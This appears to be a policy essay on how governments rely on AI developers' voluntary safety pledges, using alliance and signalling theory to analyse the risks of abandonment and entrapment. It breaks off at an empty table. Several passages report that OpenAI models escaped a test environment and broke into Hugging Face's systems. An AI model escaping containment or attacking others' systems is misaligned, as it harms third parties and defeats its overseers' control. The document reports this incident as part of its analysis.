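# Government reliance on AI companies' safety pledges and the risk of abandonment

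## What governments rely on when they accept a company's safety pledge

A safety pledge is a company's public promise about how it will develop, test, secure or release AI. No law or contract obliges the company to keep it. Since 2023, governments, mainly those of the United States and the United Kingdom, have collected several pledges from the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models. One of the most recent is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now also called SpaceXAI.

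The companies made four promises, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Each promised to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, so that they do not, for example, break into computer systems. Each will give an internal team the power to check those controls. Each will also bring in an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

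Congress has passed no law that requires any of this. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called the pact a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The signatories allowed for later legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The pledge can't be called the only reason no law has passed, since House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus in Congress was "elusive" and that events had overtaken earlier proposals. But Trump argued that the companies could monitor themselves without further regulation, and a government that reasons this way is relying on the pledge.

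A government relies on a company's safety pledge when it forgoes a law, a contract term, a second supplier or a capability of its own because it expects the pledge to hold. For example, a ministry might shelve a bill on compulsory model testing because developers have promised to test anyway. Abandonment occurs when the company fails to do what the government relied on it to do, whether it withdraws openly, reinterprets the pledge or quietly fails to carry it out. A developer abandons a government testing body if it promises early access and then releases its next model without sending it. Entrapment occurs when the company draws the government into burdens or conflicts over interests the government doesn't share, or shares only in part. This happens to a minister who has praised a developer's safeguards and then has to answer in parliament for a model that broke into somebody's servers.

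An undisclosed option is a course of action that a company keeps available without telling those who rely on its pledge. For example, a developer might promise to hold back any model that could help build a biological weapon, while its executives privately agree to release one if a competitor does so first. Agreeing to this does not break the promise, and the government has no reason to change its plans because it does not know about the agreement.

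Several pledges also rely on a safety framework, a published policy that ties named capability levels to safeguards the developer says it will apply. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

### The main pledges and their terms

The Biden White House brokered a first set of commitments with seven companies on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*. The White House document that sets out the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises.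 The companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

Where the promises in that text mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the reference points. If "current" means July 2023, almost every major model since then is covered. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, a company whose new model trails its rivals' could argue that these promises do not cover it. Ee and O'Brien (2023) note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but did not say how the results would affect the decision to release. A company could therefore find a serious flaw and release the model anyway without breaking its red-teaming promise.

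The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, are more demanding. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which gives the full text, lists sixteen organisations, including Zhipu.ai of China, Mistral AI of France and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also lists those that joined later. Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

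That is the strongest sentence in any of these documents, but its force depends on the company, which sets the threshold (with government input "as appropriate") and judges whether a model has crossed it. The signatories also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided that they publish the change and their reasons. A government that reads the text therefore knows that the promise can change, but not when. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers' frameworks, found commitments too vague for outsiders to determine easily whether a company had kept them.

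The American review framework of August 2026 is harder to describe because the White House did not publish it. Trump ordered it on 2 June. Under the order, companies may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release; an earlier draft had 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Axios first reported that the administration had finished the framework, and an official confirmed this without describing the contents, according to CBS News's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. One reported detail is that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

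The text of the White House framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A day earlier, a coalition that included Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, groups that seldom agree on regulation, had asked Trump to release it. In its letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the coalition accepted that some portions might need to stay confidential, but not the standards and requirements. Without those, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is honouring the framework.

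There is also a dispute over whether the review is voluntary. Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement, but ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department removed two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, from public access by applying export controls to them. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, interpreted this as an implicit threat to every other developer in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), though it conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a company deciding whether to refuse a review would have to consider the episode.

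The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 came out of meetings that King Charles III convened and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, facilitated. Reports disagree on whether anyone signed. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), also citing the BBC, reports that the companies agreed to the principles but none formally signed. Whether they signed matters less than it might seem, because the wording is vague. A typical line, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which is too loose for anyone to show that a company broke it. IT-Online's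 *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the stated aim was to frame human values and limits rather than to prescribe a regulatory system.

The Joint Commitment, by contrast, has become more specific since September. On 3 December the White House announced dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date. LaCasse, citing a Semafor report, described the deadlines as binding but added that the repercussions for missing them, if any, are unknown.

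| Pledge | Who joined | Main promises | Who checks | What follows a breach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; 16 companies by July 2024 | Red-team major new models, guard unreleased models against theft, mark AI-made audio and images, report capabilities and limits | No named auditor | No stated penalty | White House; FedScoop |
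| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 organisations at first, more by February 2025 | Publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, withhold a model whose risks exceed them | The company, which explains how outsiders take part, "if at all" | No stated penalty | AGORA; UK government |
| US voluntary review framework, August 2026 | No public list | Under the June order, government access up to 30 days before release | The federal government, by unpublished criteria | No published penalty | CBS News |
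| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, 29 September 2026 | Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an external auditor, a board committee | An auditor the company hires, and its own board committee | No announced enforcement mechanism | Tom's Hardware; Duball |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and others; reports differ on signing | Ten principles, including human control and AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" | Nobody; no reporting duty | No enforcement | Freedom Bunker; LaCasse |

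### What a government loses if the pledge lapses

When a company abandons a safety pledge, the government's loss depends on what it gave up by relying on the pledge, so the same pledge can be nearly harmless to one government body and dangerous to another.

A regulator or legislature that holds back a law because a company has made a safety pledge loses time if the pledge fails. It has to start drafting then, without the reporting duties and trained inspectors that an earlier law would have provided. The Biden and Trump administrations differ in how much they have relied on such pledges. The Biden White House described its commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and later used the Defense Production Act to require companies operating large models to share their safety measures with the government. Trump revoked that requirement on his first day in office, 20 January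 2025, and the voluntary review of June 2026 closely resembles it, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A company that abandoned its pledge in 2023 would have done so with regulation on the way, but pledges in 2026 have much less regulation behind them.

Holding back from legislation can be reasonable. Johnson complained that the technology had made earlier proposals obsolete, which is a real difficulty for anyone drafting a statute, and companies can amend a pledge faster than Congress can amend an act. Trump was worried about competition, and Newsday (2026) reported that he postponed an earlier signing ceremony because a similar policy might weaken America's technological lead. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as in many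 ways a positive step but listed questions it leaves unanswered. A government that accepts a pledge gives up only the law it would otherwise have passed, so it loses little if Congress would have stayed deadlocked anyway.

A safety pledge can weaken the push for a law. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether the White House commitments would help bring about regulation or block it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led a report on AI safety for the Seoul summit, welcomed the commitments made there but told Tech Monitor (2024) that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

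A safety institute that depends on developers for access cannot test a model before release if the developer withholds it. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let Britain's institute, a government body, test their systems before deployment. By late April 2024, three had reportedly not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). An institute in that position can still examine the public version, as any customer can, but its findings come too late to change the release. It also has a reason to complain quietly, since the same developer decides whether to hand over the next model.

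The Seoul text has a further weakness for governments outside the United States. Companies promised to share information too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where each company has its headquarters. For Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that country is the United States. The text does not guarantee that Britain, which co-hosted the summit, counts as a trusted actor for these three companies. The European Commission had to negotiate its own agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, which it confirmed only on 1 June 2026, after the model's launch in April.

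**A military or agency that builds a product into its work** and then has to drop it loses a working tool, perhaps in the middle of an operation, and has to pay for a replacement, new security approvals and retraining. The cost rises with every system the agency connects to the model. Its contract covers part of what it relies on, but doesn't include the developer's safety framework unless someone writes it in, and the developer can revise that framework.

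A government body that uses a company's model can also suffer when the company keeps its pledge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes conditions under which developers would halt deployment if their safeguards proved insufficient. A legislature that relied on the framework would welcome such a halt, but a military command that had built the model into its logistics would lose its supplier. A company's limits on how customers may use its product can have the same effect, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic since February 2026 has centred on Anthropic's terms of supply.

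### When an official has vouched for the company

Abandonment leaves a government without something it expected. Entrapment can begin while the relationship is going well, when an official publicly praises the company, because later criticism of the company is then partly criticism of the official's judgement.

In May 2024 Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given reports that developers had not provided the access they promised. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were "a historic first". It had spent months obtaining those promises, and admitting that developers had not kept an earlier one would have damaged its own achievement. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that he saw "tremendous self-policing" among the developers. The New York Times had just reported, based on company emails,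 that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Trump had based his case against regulation on the companies' good conduct, so each report of this kind now counts against his policy as well as against OpenAI.

Officials find it harder to criticize a model they have approved for release than one they have only praised. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. This was a setback for the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. That same month GPT-5.6 Sol and other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and carried out the Hugging Face attack. The attack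 does not prove that the officials were careless, because they had approved a public launch and the attack began inside a company test. But having just approved the model, they would find it awkward to call it unsafe.

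## What alliance theory says about a partner that may leave

The terms "abandonment" and "entrapment" come from the study of military alliances. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Snyder credited the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum with introducing them and built a theory of alliances around them. Snyder later examined twenty-two episodes of bargaining between European allies, including France and Russia, from 1879 to 1914 in *Alliance Politics* (1997).

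Snyder's theory is about alliances between states, so applying it to a government and an AI developer is an inference, and it fits better in some places than in others. The closest work on companies is *Digital corporate autonomy* (Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues, 2025), which starts from technology firms' control over infrastructure rather than from the two fears Snyder described.

### Why reducing one risk tends to raise the other

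Snyder starts with states that have already allied against a common opponent. No state can be sure what its partner will do in a crisis, and no court will enforce the treaty, so each has to decide how firmly to support its partner.

When a state firmly supports its partner, the partner has less reason to look for other allies, so the risk of abandonment falls. But the partner may become more stubborn towards the opponent because it expects help if things go wrong, which raises the risk of entrapment. The state also gives up some of its freedom to ally with others and some of its bargaining power over the partner.

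A state that keeps its distance from a partner can restrain it by threatening to stay out of any war the partner provokes, but the partner may decide that the alliance is worth little and leave. Snyder called the choice between distance and commitment the "alliance security dilemma". Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, faced it for years. He realised that Britain's tightening links with France and Russia were provoking Germany, but according to Snyder he could do little to reassure Germany because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried.

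The more a government supports a developer, for example through public praise, contracts or a decision not to legislate, the more reason the developer has to go on cooperating. But the government also has more to explain when a model does harm, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. A government that drafts a bill or buys from a rival avoids that embarrassment and may make the developer more careful, but it also gives the developer less reason to send its models early for testing.

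The trade-off is only a tendency, because allies can change the terms of their alliance. Leppo, in *Crafting Commitment*, argues that states manage both risks through treaty design, by deciding how precisely a treaty defines the conditions for action and how far it integrates their armed forces. By the same reasoning, a contract that required a developer to hand over each new model 30 days before release would make abandonment less likely without requiring any minister to defend the developer's conduct. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that weaker allies in a crisis manage both risks at once, for example by coordinating policy with their partner while seeking help from other countries. A small country's safety institute could do something similar by testing models jointly with other institutes.

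Scholars disagree about how often entrapment happens. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reported that nobody had identified a war that an emboldened ally had dragged the United States into, although concern for its reputation or its allies' interests had contributed to its wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, replies that the Ottoman Empire entrapped Britain before the Crimean War. He argues that a weaker partner is likely to entrap a stronger one when its allegiance gives the stronger one an advantage over rival powers and the arrangement is informal, with no clear point at which support ends.

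Both of Onea's conditions fit relations between Washington and the leading American developers fairly well. Trump treats the companies as a source of national advantage, and no document defines how far officials will go in defending a company they have praised. But the Ottomans drew Britain in on purpose, whereas there is no sign that OpenAI wanted officials to have to answer for the Hugging Face attack. The comparison therefore applies only to the officials' position.

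### The forms that abandonment takes

Abandonment in Snyder's theory ranges from changing sides to withholding help that a partner expected. When he discussed France and Russia before 1914, he had to specify that he meant a broken obligation, not a change of sides. The table applies this distinction to developers.

| Form of abandonment | What an ally does | What an AI developer might do | When the government would find out |
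|---|---|---|---|
| Realignment | Joins the opponent | Moves its operations or its best models to a rival government's territory | Almost at once |
| De-alignment | Cancels the treaty | Withdraws publicly from the Seoul commitments | At once |
| Reneging | Breaks a specific obligation but remains an ally | Remains a signatory but does not send a model for a promised test | At release, if anyone checks |
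| Withholding expected support | Decides that the treaty does not cover this war | Decides that its new model falls below a threshold it set itself | Perhaps never |

Russia withheld expected support from Armenia in 2020 when it declined to fight Azerbaijan, arguing that its treaty with Armenia covered only Armenian territory and that the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh. The phrase "the current industry frontier" in the 2023 White House commitments similarly allows developers to argue that a model is not covered. A government that watches only for public withdrawals would not notice a developer doing this. It would also have missed the developers that reportedly had not given Britain's institute early access by April 2024.

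### What governs the balance

Dependence matters most. Snyder separated direct dependence, a state's need for its ally's help, from indirect dependence, its interest in keeping its opponent from controlling the ally. In the Cold War, Western Europe depended directly on American protection. The United States did not need European protection in the same way, but it depended on Europe indirectly because it wanted to contain Soviet power.

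An agency whose staff use a model every day depends directly on the model's developer. A government that uses none of the developer's products may still depend on the developer indirectly if it wants its country's AI industry to stay ahead of China's. Indirect dependence weakens a government's threats, because a developer has less to fear from officials who think that damaging it would help a rival power.

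Dependence also affects which partner increases its commitment when an alliance is strengthened. Before 1914 France strengthened its alliance with Russia by increasing its own commitment, but it strengthened its ties with Britain by extracting a firmer British one. Snyder's explanation is that France was the more dependent partner in its relationship with Russia and the less dependent one in its relationship with Britain. By the same logic, a government that badly needs one developer will tend to offer it contracts or lighter rules, whereas a government with three usable suppliers can ask each for a firmer promise.

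A vague commitment gives more bargaining power to the party making it, as Snyder noted, but leaves the partner more worried about abandonment. Shelton (2010), in *Alliance Risk Tolerance and Regime Type*, distinguishes written alliances, which states cannot violate without some damage to their reputation, from informal alignments, which leave them more latitude. A safety pledge is public and in writing, like a written alliance, but the Seoul text leaves the thresholds and any later changes to the company, so the company has the latitude of an informal partner on the points that matter most.

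Governments can be vague too. The United States deliberately kept its commitments to Taiwan vague so that Taipei could not drag it into a war. According to The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict*, the 1958 crisis, when China shelled two Taiwanese islands, exposed the limits of this approach. Similarly, a government can keep an AI company guessing by never saying whether it would legislate after a broken pledge. Trump gave up some of that leverage when he argued against further regulation.

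Shared interests give companies much more reason to keep some promises in a pledge than others. The companies that joined the White House commitments promised to guard unreleased models against theft, which they would want to do anyway, since a thief could sell the results of their research. The Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model would require a company to give up revenue, perhaps while a competitor sells something similar. Interests can also change after a company makes a promise. Leeds and Savun found in *Terminating Alliances* that states tend to leave alliances when the value of the alliance to them changes, and less often when breaking it would harm them. A rival's release could change the value of a safety pledge to a developer within a week.

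A partner's past conduct is limited evidence of whether it will abandon a government. Most allies keep their promises when war comes, according to research reviewed in *Previous commitments & future promises*, but few scholars have examined how breaking a commitment affects a state's ability to make new ones. AI developers also have short records. Even if a developer has published every report it promised, it has not shown that it would keep a promise to hold back a finished model.

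A partner with a good record may also fail to keep a commitment because someone else stops it, which political scientists call involuntary defection. For example, a foreign ministry that had built its work around Anthropic's Mythos or Fable before June 2026 could have lost its tool when the US Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, even though Anthropic had not chosen to withdraw it.

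### When relying on a pledge is worthwhile

A simple calculation shows how dependence changes a government's decision whether to protect itself against abandonment. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. Suppose a government loses L if a company abandons its pledge. It can prevent the whole loss by passing a law or arranging a second supplier in advance, which costs 2.

If abandonment has probability p and causes a loss of L, the average loss from relying on the pledge is p × L. The loss from insuring is 2, so relying has the lower average loss when p is less than 2/L.

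| Loss if the company abandons its pledge (L) | Relying is cheaper if the chance is below | Average loss at a 10% chance | Cheaper choice at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 1 | Rely |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | No difference |
| 40 | 5% | 4 | Insure |

An agency might begin by using a model to summarise documents. Losing the model would be a nuisance, so L is 10, and the agency can reasonably rely on the pledge if the chance of abandonment is below 20%. Three years later, it has connected the model to its logistics and case files and retrained its staff to work with it. L is now 40, and the limit has fallen to 5%. The company's pledge is unchanged and the chance of abandonment is still 10%, but that is now above the limit, so relying on the pledge is no longer the better choice.

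The price of insurance is likely to rise over the same period because the agency has more systems to convert. If insuring in the third year costs 6 and the average loss is 4, the agency does best to keep relying on the company. It would have done better to pay 2 at the start, if that payment had also covered the later years. An agency that compares only this year's loss with this year's price can become badly exposed without making an obvious mistake in any single year.

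A company's undisclosed option to abandon its pledge does more damage as L, the loss from abandonment, grows. Suppose officials estimate the chance of abandonment at 4% when it is really 15%, because executives have privately agreed to drop the pledge if a competitor does so first. When L is 10, relying on the pledge is still the better choice because 15% is below the limit of 20%, so the officials' error does no harm. When L is 40, the limit falls to 5%. Officials still rely on the pledge because their estimate is 4%, and they accept an average loss of 6 to save 2.

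Insurance seldom prevents the whole loss. If a second supplier could replace only half of what the agency loses, paying for one would make sense only if the chance of abandonment were above 10%, when the loss L is 40. But a government that could not survive the loss, such as one in the middle of a war, should insure at a lower chance than a calculation based on average losses suggests. Nobody has a good estimate of p, the chance of abandonment, for any of the current pledges, so a government can use the calculation mainly to find how large an error in p it could tolerate.

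### Where a company is unlike an ally

In his simplified model, Snyder assumed that states are roughly equal in strength, that none can know the others' intentions, and that once a war begins there is no time to form a successful defensive alliance.

Governments are as uncertain about a developer's intentions as Snyder's states were about each other's, but they have more power over the developer than those states had over their allies. France could not pass a law that bound Russia, but a government can legislate for any company on its territory, buy from another company or apply export controls. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay describe the problem of moral hazard, in which a state that expects its allies' help bargains more aggressively. They report that scholars see three responses: avoiding alliances, choosing partners carefully and designing treaties carefully. A government can discourage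 recklessness more directly than an ally can, because it can add fines and inspections to these responses.

These powers help less if the government can't use them in time. Congress may take years to pass a law, while a developer can release a model in a day. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), no later law can recall the copies. A government that starts preparing only then is almost as badly off as a state that looks for allies after an invasion has started. It would be much better off with a bill already drafted or a second supplier already under contract.

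States in an alliance also negotiate their promises with each other, whereas usually only the company makes a safety pledge. When the government refrains from legislating in return, it seldom says so in writing, so neither side can easily show that the other has broken the bargain. A company might keep every promise it made in 2023 and still face a new law in 2027, which gives it a reason to keep other options open.

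Snyder also treated each state as a single rational actor and left out domestic politics. That simplification fits companies and governments badly. A developer's safety staff may intend to keep a pledge, but its investors may consider the pledge too expensive once a competitor has released a stronger model. Within a government, a legislature may have relied on the pledge, a ministry may have bought the product and a safety institute may be waiting for access. The company could abandon the institute while the ministry continues to praise the company.

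Developers serve several governments at once, and the theory is more useful on this point. Snyder found the alliance dilemma more severe before 1914, when several great powers could change partners, than in the Cold War, when Western Europe had no alternative ally. American developers sell worldwide but could hardly move to China, so the American government has little reason to fear that they will change sides. The British government's worry is instead that a developer could satisfy the American government and give Britain access late or not at all, without leaving the Western market.

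Companies have the same two fears about governments. A developer may spend heavily on a product for one ministry and then lose the contract, or find its model used in an operation it objects to. Rubin argues that a state may justifiably break its duty to defend a military ally if it reasonably believes that the ally is very likely to entrap it soon and it cannot reduce that likelihood. A developer could make a similar argument for refusing a military use if it had first tried to negotiate limits. The argument is much weaker for skipping a promised safety test, because the test would not draw the developer into anyone else's conflict.

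### Corporate autonomy and the power of home states

Many scholars of economic statecraft assume that companies do what their governments tell them. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, for example, originated an influential theory that a state can harm other states if it has authority over the central points in networks of money, goods and information. In 2021 they conceded that the theory had treated businesses as "passive transmitters of state policy".

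Broeders and colleagues argue that large technology companies have digital corporate autonomy, meaning enough economic and political power to decide for themselves whether to comply with a government, negotiate with it or defy it. They say the companies have this autonomy because they own infrastructure that states need and cannot quickly replace, and because governments increasingly deal with them through informal arrangements, which leave more freedom to act than treaties or statutes do.

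After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft moved the Ukrainian government's data to data centres abroad free of charge, a service worth $540 million. As far as is known, the American government had not asked Microsoft or Amazon for the kind of help they gave. The help served Ukraine well, but it left the country's defence dependent on the goodwill of companies that had weighed their own interests.

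The ASML case is closer to a dispute over a pledge. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal and secret understanding to restrict sales of such equipment to China. ASML said it would comply with the Dutch export controls that followed, but only to the letter, by limiting sales of its most advanced machines. Chinese customers hurried to buy older types before the Dutch licensing rules took effect. When the United States wanted those sales to stop, Dutch officials advised it to contact ASML directly. In 2024 the Netherlands set aside $2.5 billion for infrastructure and education around Eindhoven, where ASML is based, partly to keep the company from moving major operations abroad.

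The same case supports the view that home states remain more powerful than their companies. ASML obeyed the Dutch controls. The United States then tightened its own rules, which came to cover any advanced chipmaking equipment with American components, and it could also have restricted ASML's access to finance, supplies and skilled staff. Broeders and colleagues themselves describe the company's response as, at best, reluctant compliance. They chose the digital sector because corporate autonomy should be easiest to see there, so their two cases do not show how common such autonomy is.

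AI developers probably have less autonomy than ASML in one respect. Nobody else makes ASML's most advanced machines, but several companies sell frontier models, so an agency that loses one can often move to another at some cost. Switching gets harder as the agency builds a particular model into its work. Washington has also shown that it will coerce a developer, by imposing export controls on Mythos and Fable.

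However, most of the bargaining power belongs to the developer's home state, which for most frontier developers is the United States. The European Commission can set conditions for selling in its large market, yet it still had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos. A small country with neither the developer's headquarters nor a large market would lose as much as anyone if it had built its public services on the model, but it would have far less power to hold the developer to its promise.

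## What signalling theory says about vague promises and undisclosed options

A government that cannot force a developer to keep a safety pledge has to judge whether the developer means it. A company that doesn't intend to keep its word could publish the same pledge as one that does, so the government cannot judge by the text alone. Signalling theory, a branch of game theory, describes when someone who has private information and a reason to exaggerate can convince someone who lacks that information.

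### Why a vague pledge may be the only believable one

Cheap talk is a statement that nobody can enforce and that the sender gives up nothing by making. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that it can still convey information when the two sides' interests are close enough. In their model, a sender with private knowledge makes a statement, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. At best, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

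To apply this to a pledge, suppose that a company's willingness to keep it is a number m between 0 and 1. At 0 the company would drop the pledge at the first inconvenience, and at 1 it would keep it whatever happened. The company knows m. The government knows only that every value is equally likely, and it wants its estimate, y, to be accurate. The company wants the estimate to exceed m by b, because a government with more confidence in the pledge is less likely to legislate. The government's loss is (y − m)² and the company's is (y − m − b)².

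Officials cannot rely on exact claims in this setting. When b is 0.1, a company at 0.5 wants the government to estimate 0.6, so it would claim 0.6 if officials took exact figures at face value. Officials who knew this would subtract 0.1, and the company would then claim 0.7.

Two broad statements can work, for example "we take safety seriously" and the stronger "we would hold back a dangerous model". Companies below some dividing point, a, make the weaker statement and companies above it make the stronger one. A government that hears the weaker statement estimates the middle of the lower range, a/2, and one that hears the stronger statement estimates (1 + a)/2. The division holds only if a company exactly at a has no preference between the two statements, which means that the estimate it wants, a + b, must lie halfway between the two estimates on offer:

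a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], so a = ½ − 2b.

When b is 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3 and the government's estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. A company at 0.2 would like an estimate of 0.3. The weaker statement produces an estimate that is 0.15 too low, and the stronger one produces an estimate that is 0.35 too high, so the company willingly chooses the weaker one. This result assumes that companies dislike large overestimates, perhaps because an official who expects too much will demand more and complain more loudly later. A company that simply wanted the highest possible estimate would always make the stronger statement, and the government would learn nothing.

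By the same reasoning, each range must be 4b wider than the range below it. Three ranges therefore fit between 0 and 1 only if b is less than 1/12 (about 0.083), so a company with a b of 0.1 has only two credible messages. When b reaches 0.25, the dividing point falls to 0 and no message is credible. The last column of the table gives the reduction in the government's average squared error, compared with hearing nothing.

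| How much the company wants to exaggerate (b) | Credible messages | Dividing points | Government's estimates | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15, 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.50 | 0% |

A government that hears the stronger statement when b is 0.1 knows that the company is not among the least willing 30%, but it can't tell a company at 0.35 from one at 0.95. Demanding sharper wording would not help, because the company at 0.35 would agree to that too. So vagueness alone is not evidence of bad faith. Vagueness also hurts the company, because its average loss in this model equals the government's plus b². The company therefore gains on average when the government knows more, which gives it a reason to accept an outside audit.

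Joint pledges fit the model badly in one respect. In the model, a less willing company chooses a weaker statement, but at Seoul sixteen organisations accepted the same text. Officials therefore could not tell from the signatures which organisations were more willing, and had to wait for the safety framework that each would write.

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that senders in laboratory experiments conveyed less as their interests diverged from the receivers', as the theory predicts. They still revealed more than predicted, so officials may learn somewhat more from a company's statements than the table suggests. However, executives who have lawyers review their statements are probably less forthcoming than experimental subjects.

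A government's own tests may make what a company tells it less informative. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) found that a receiver's private information might have this effect on the sender's messages. One possible reason is that a company has less to fear from exaggerating if it expects the tests to pull the government's estimate back down.

Cheap-talk models also assume that a sender can lie without penalty. Other models assume that a sender can keep silent but cannot lie, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two assumptions as opposite ends of a scale. The statements in safety pledges fall at different points on that scale. A false claim about tests that a company has already run may expose it to a lawsuit, but a claim about what it would do with a dangerous model in 2028 is very hard to prove false today.

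### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal is an act or statement whose costs would deter a party that did not intend to follow through. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can send one. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating audience costs, the penalties for breaking a public promise. Fearon had voters at home in mind, but a company's customers, staff and investors might also punish it for breaking a promise.

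Suppose the government's trust is worth 8 to a company that means to keep its pledge, because it expects years of contracts, and 5 to a company that plans to drop the pledge. If a convincing safety laboratory costs 3, the insincere company can build one and still gain 2, so the government can't use the laboratory to tell which kind of company it is dealing with. If the laboratory costs 6, the sincere company still gains 2 by building it but the insincere company would lose 1, so only the sincere company builds one.

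A public promise with a penalty of 6 for breaking it also keeps the insincere company out. But the sincere company never incurs the penalty, so it keeps the whole 8. This helps explain Fearon's result that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, despite a greater risk of war. The risk is greater because a leader who has staked a reputation on a threat finds it hard to back down. Similarly, a developer that has tied its hands might have to withhold a model even after new tests show it to be harmless.

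The penalty works only if the audience finds out about the breach. If there is an even chance that nobody will notice, the expected penalty falls from 6 to 3, and the insincere company makes the promise. Deterring it would then take a penalty above 10. Secrecy weakens a sunk-cost signal less, because the company has spent the money whatever it is hiding. But a company that built an expensive laboratory in 2024 can still change its mind in 2026.

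In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does later. A sender incurs a sunk cost immediately and whatever happens, but a tied-hands cost later and only after failing to follow through. Combining these features differently gives two more kinds. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. A sender incurs reducible costs immediately but can recover them by carrying out the threat or promise.

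| Kind of signal | When the company pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
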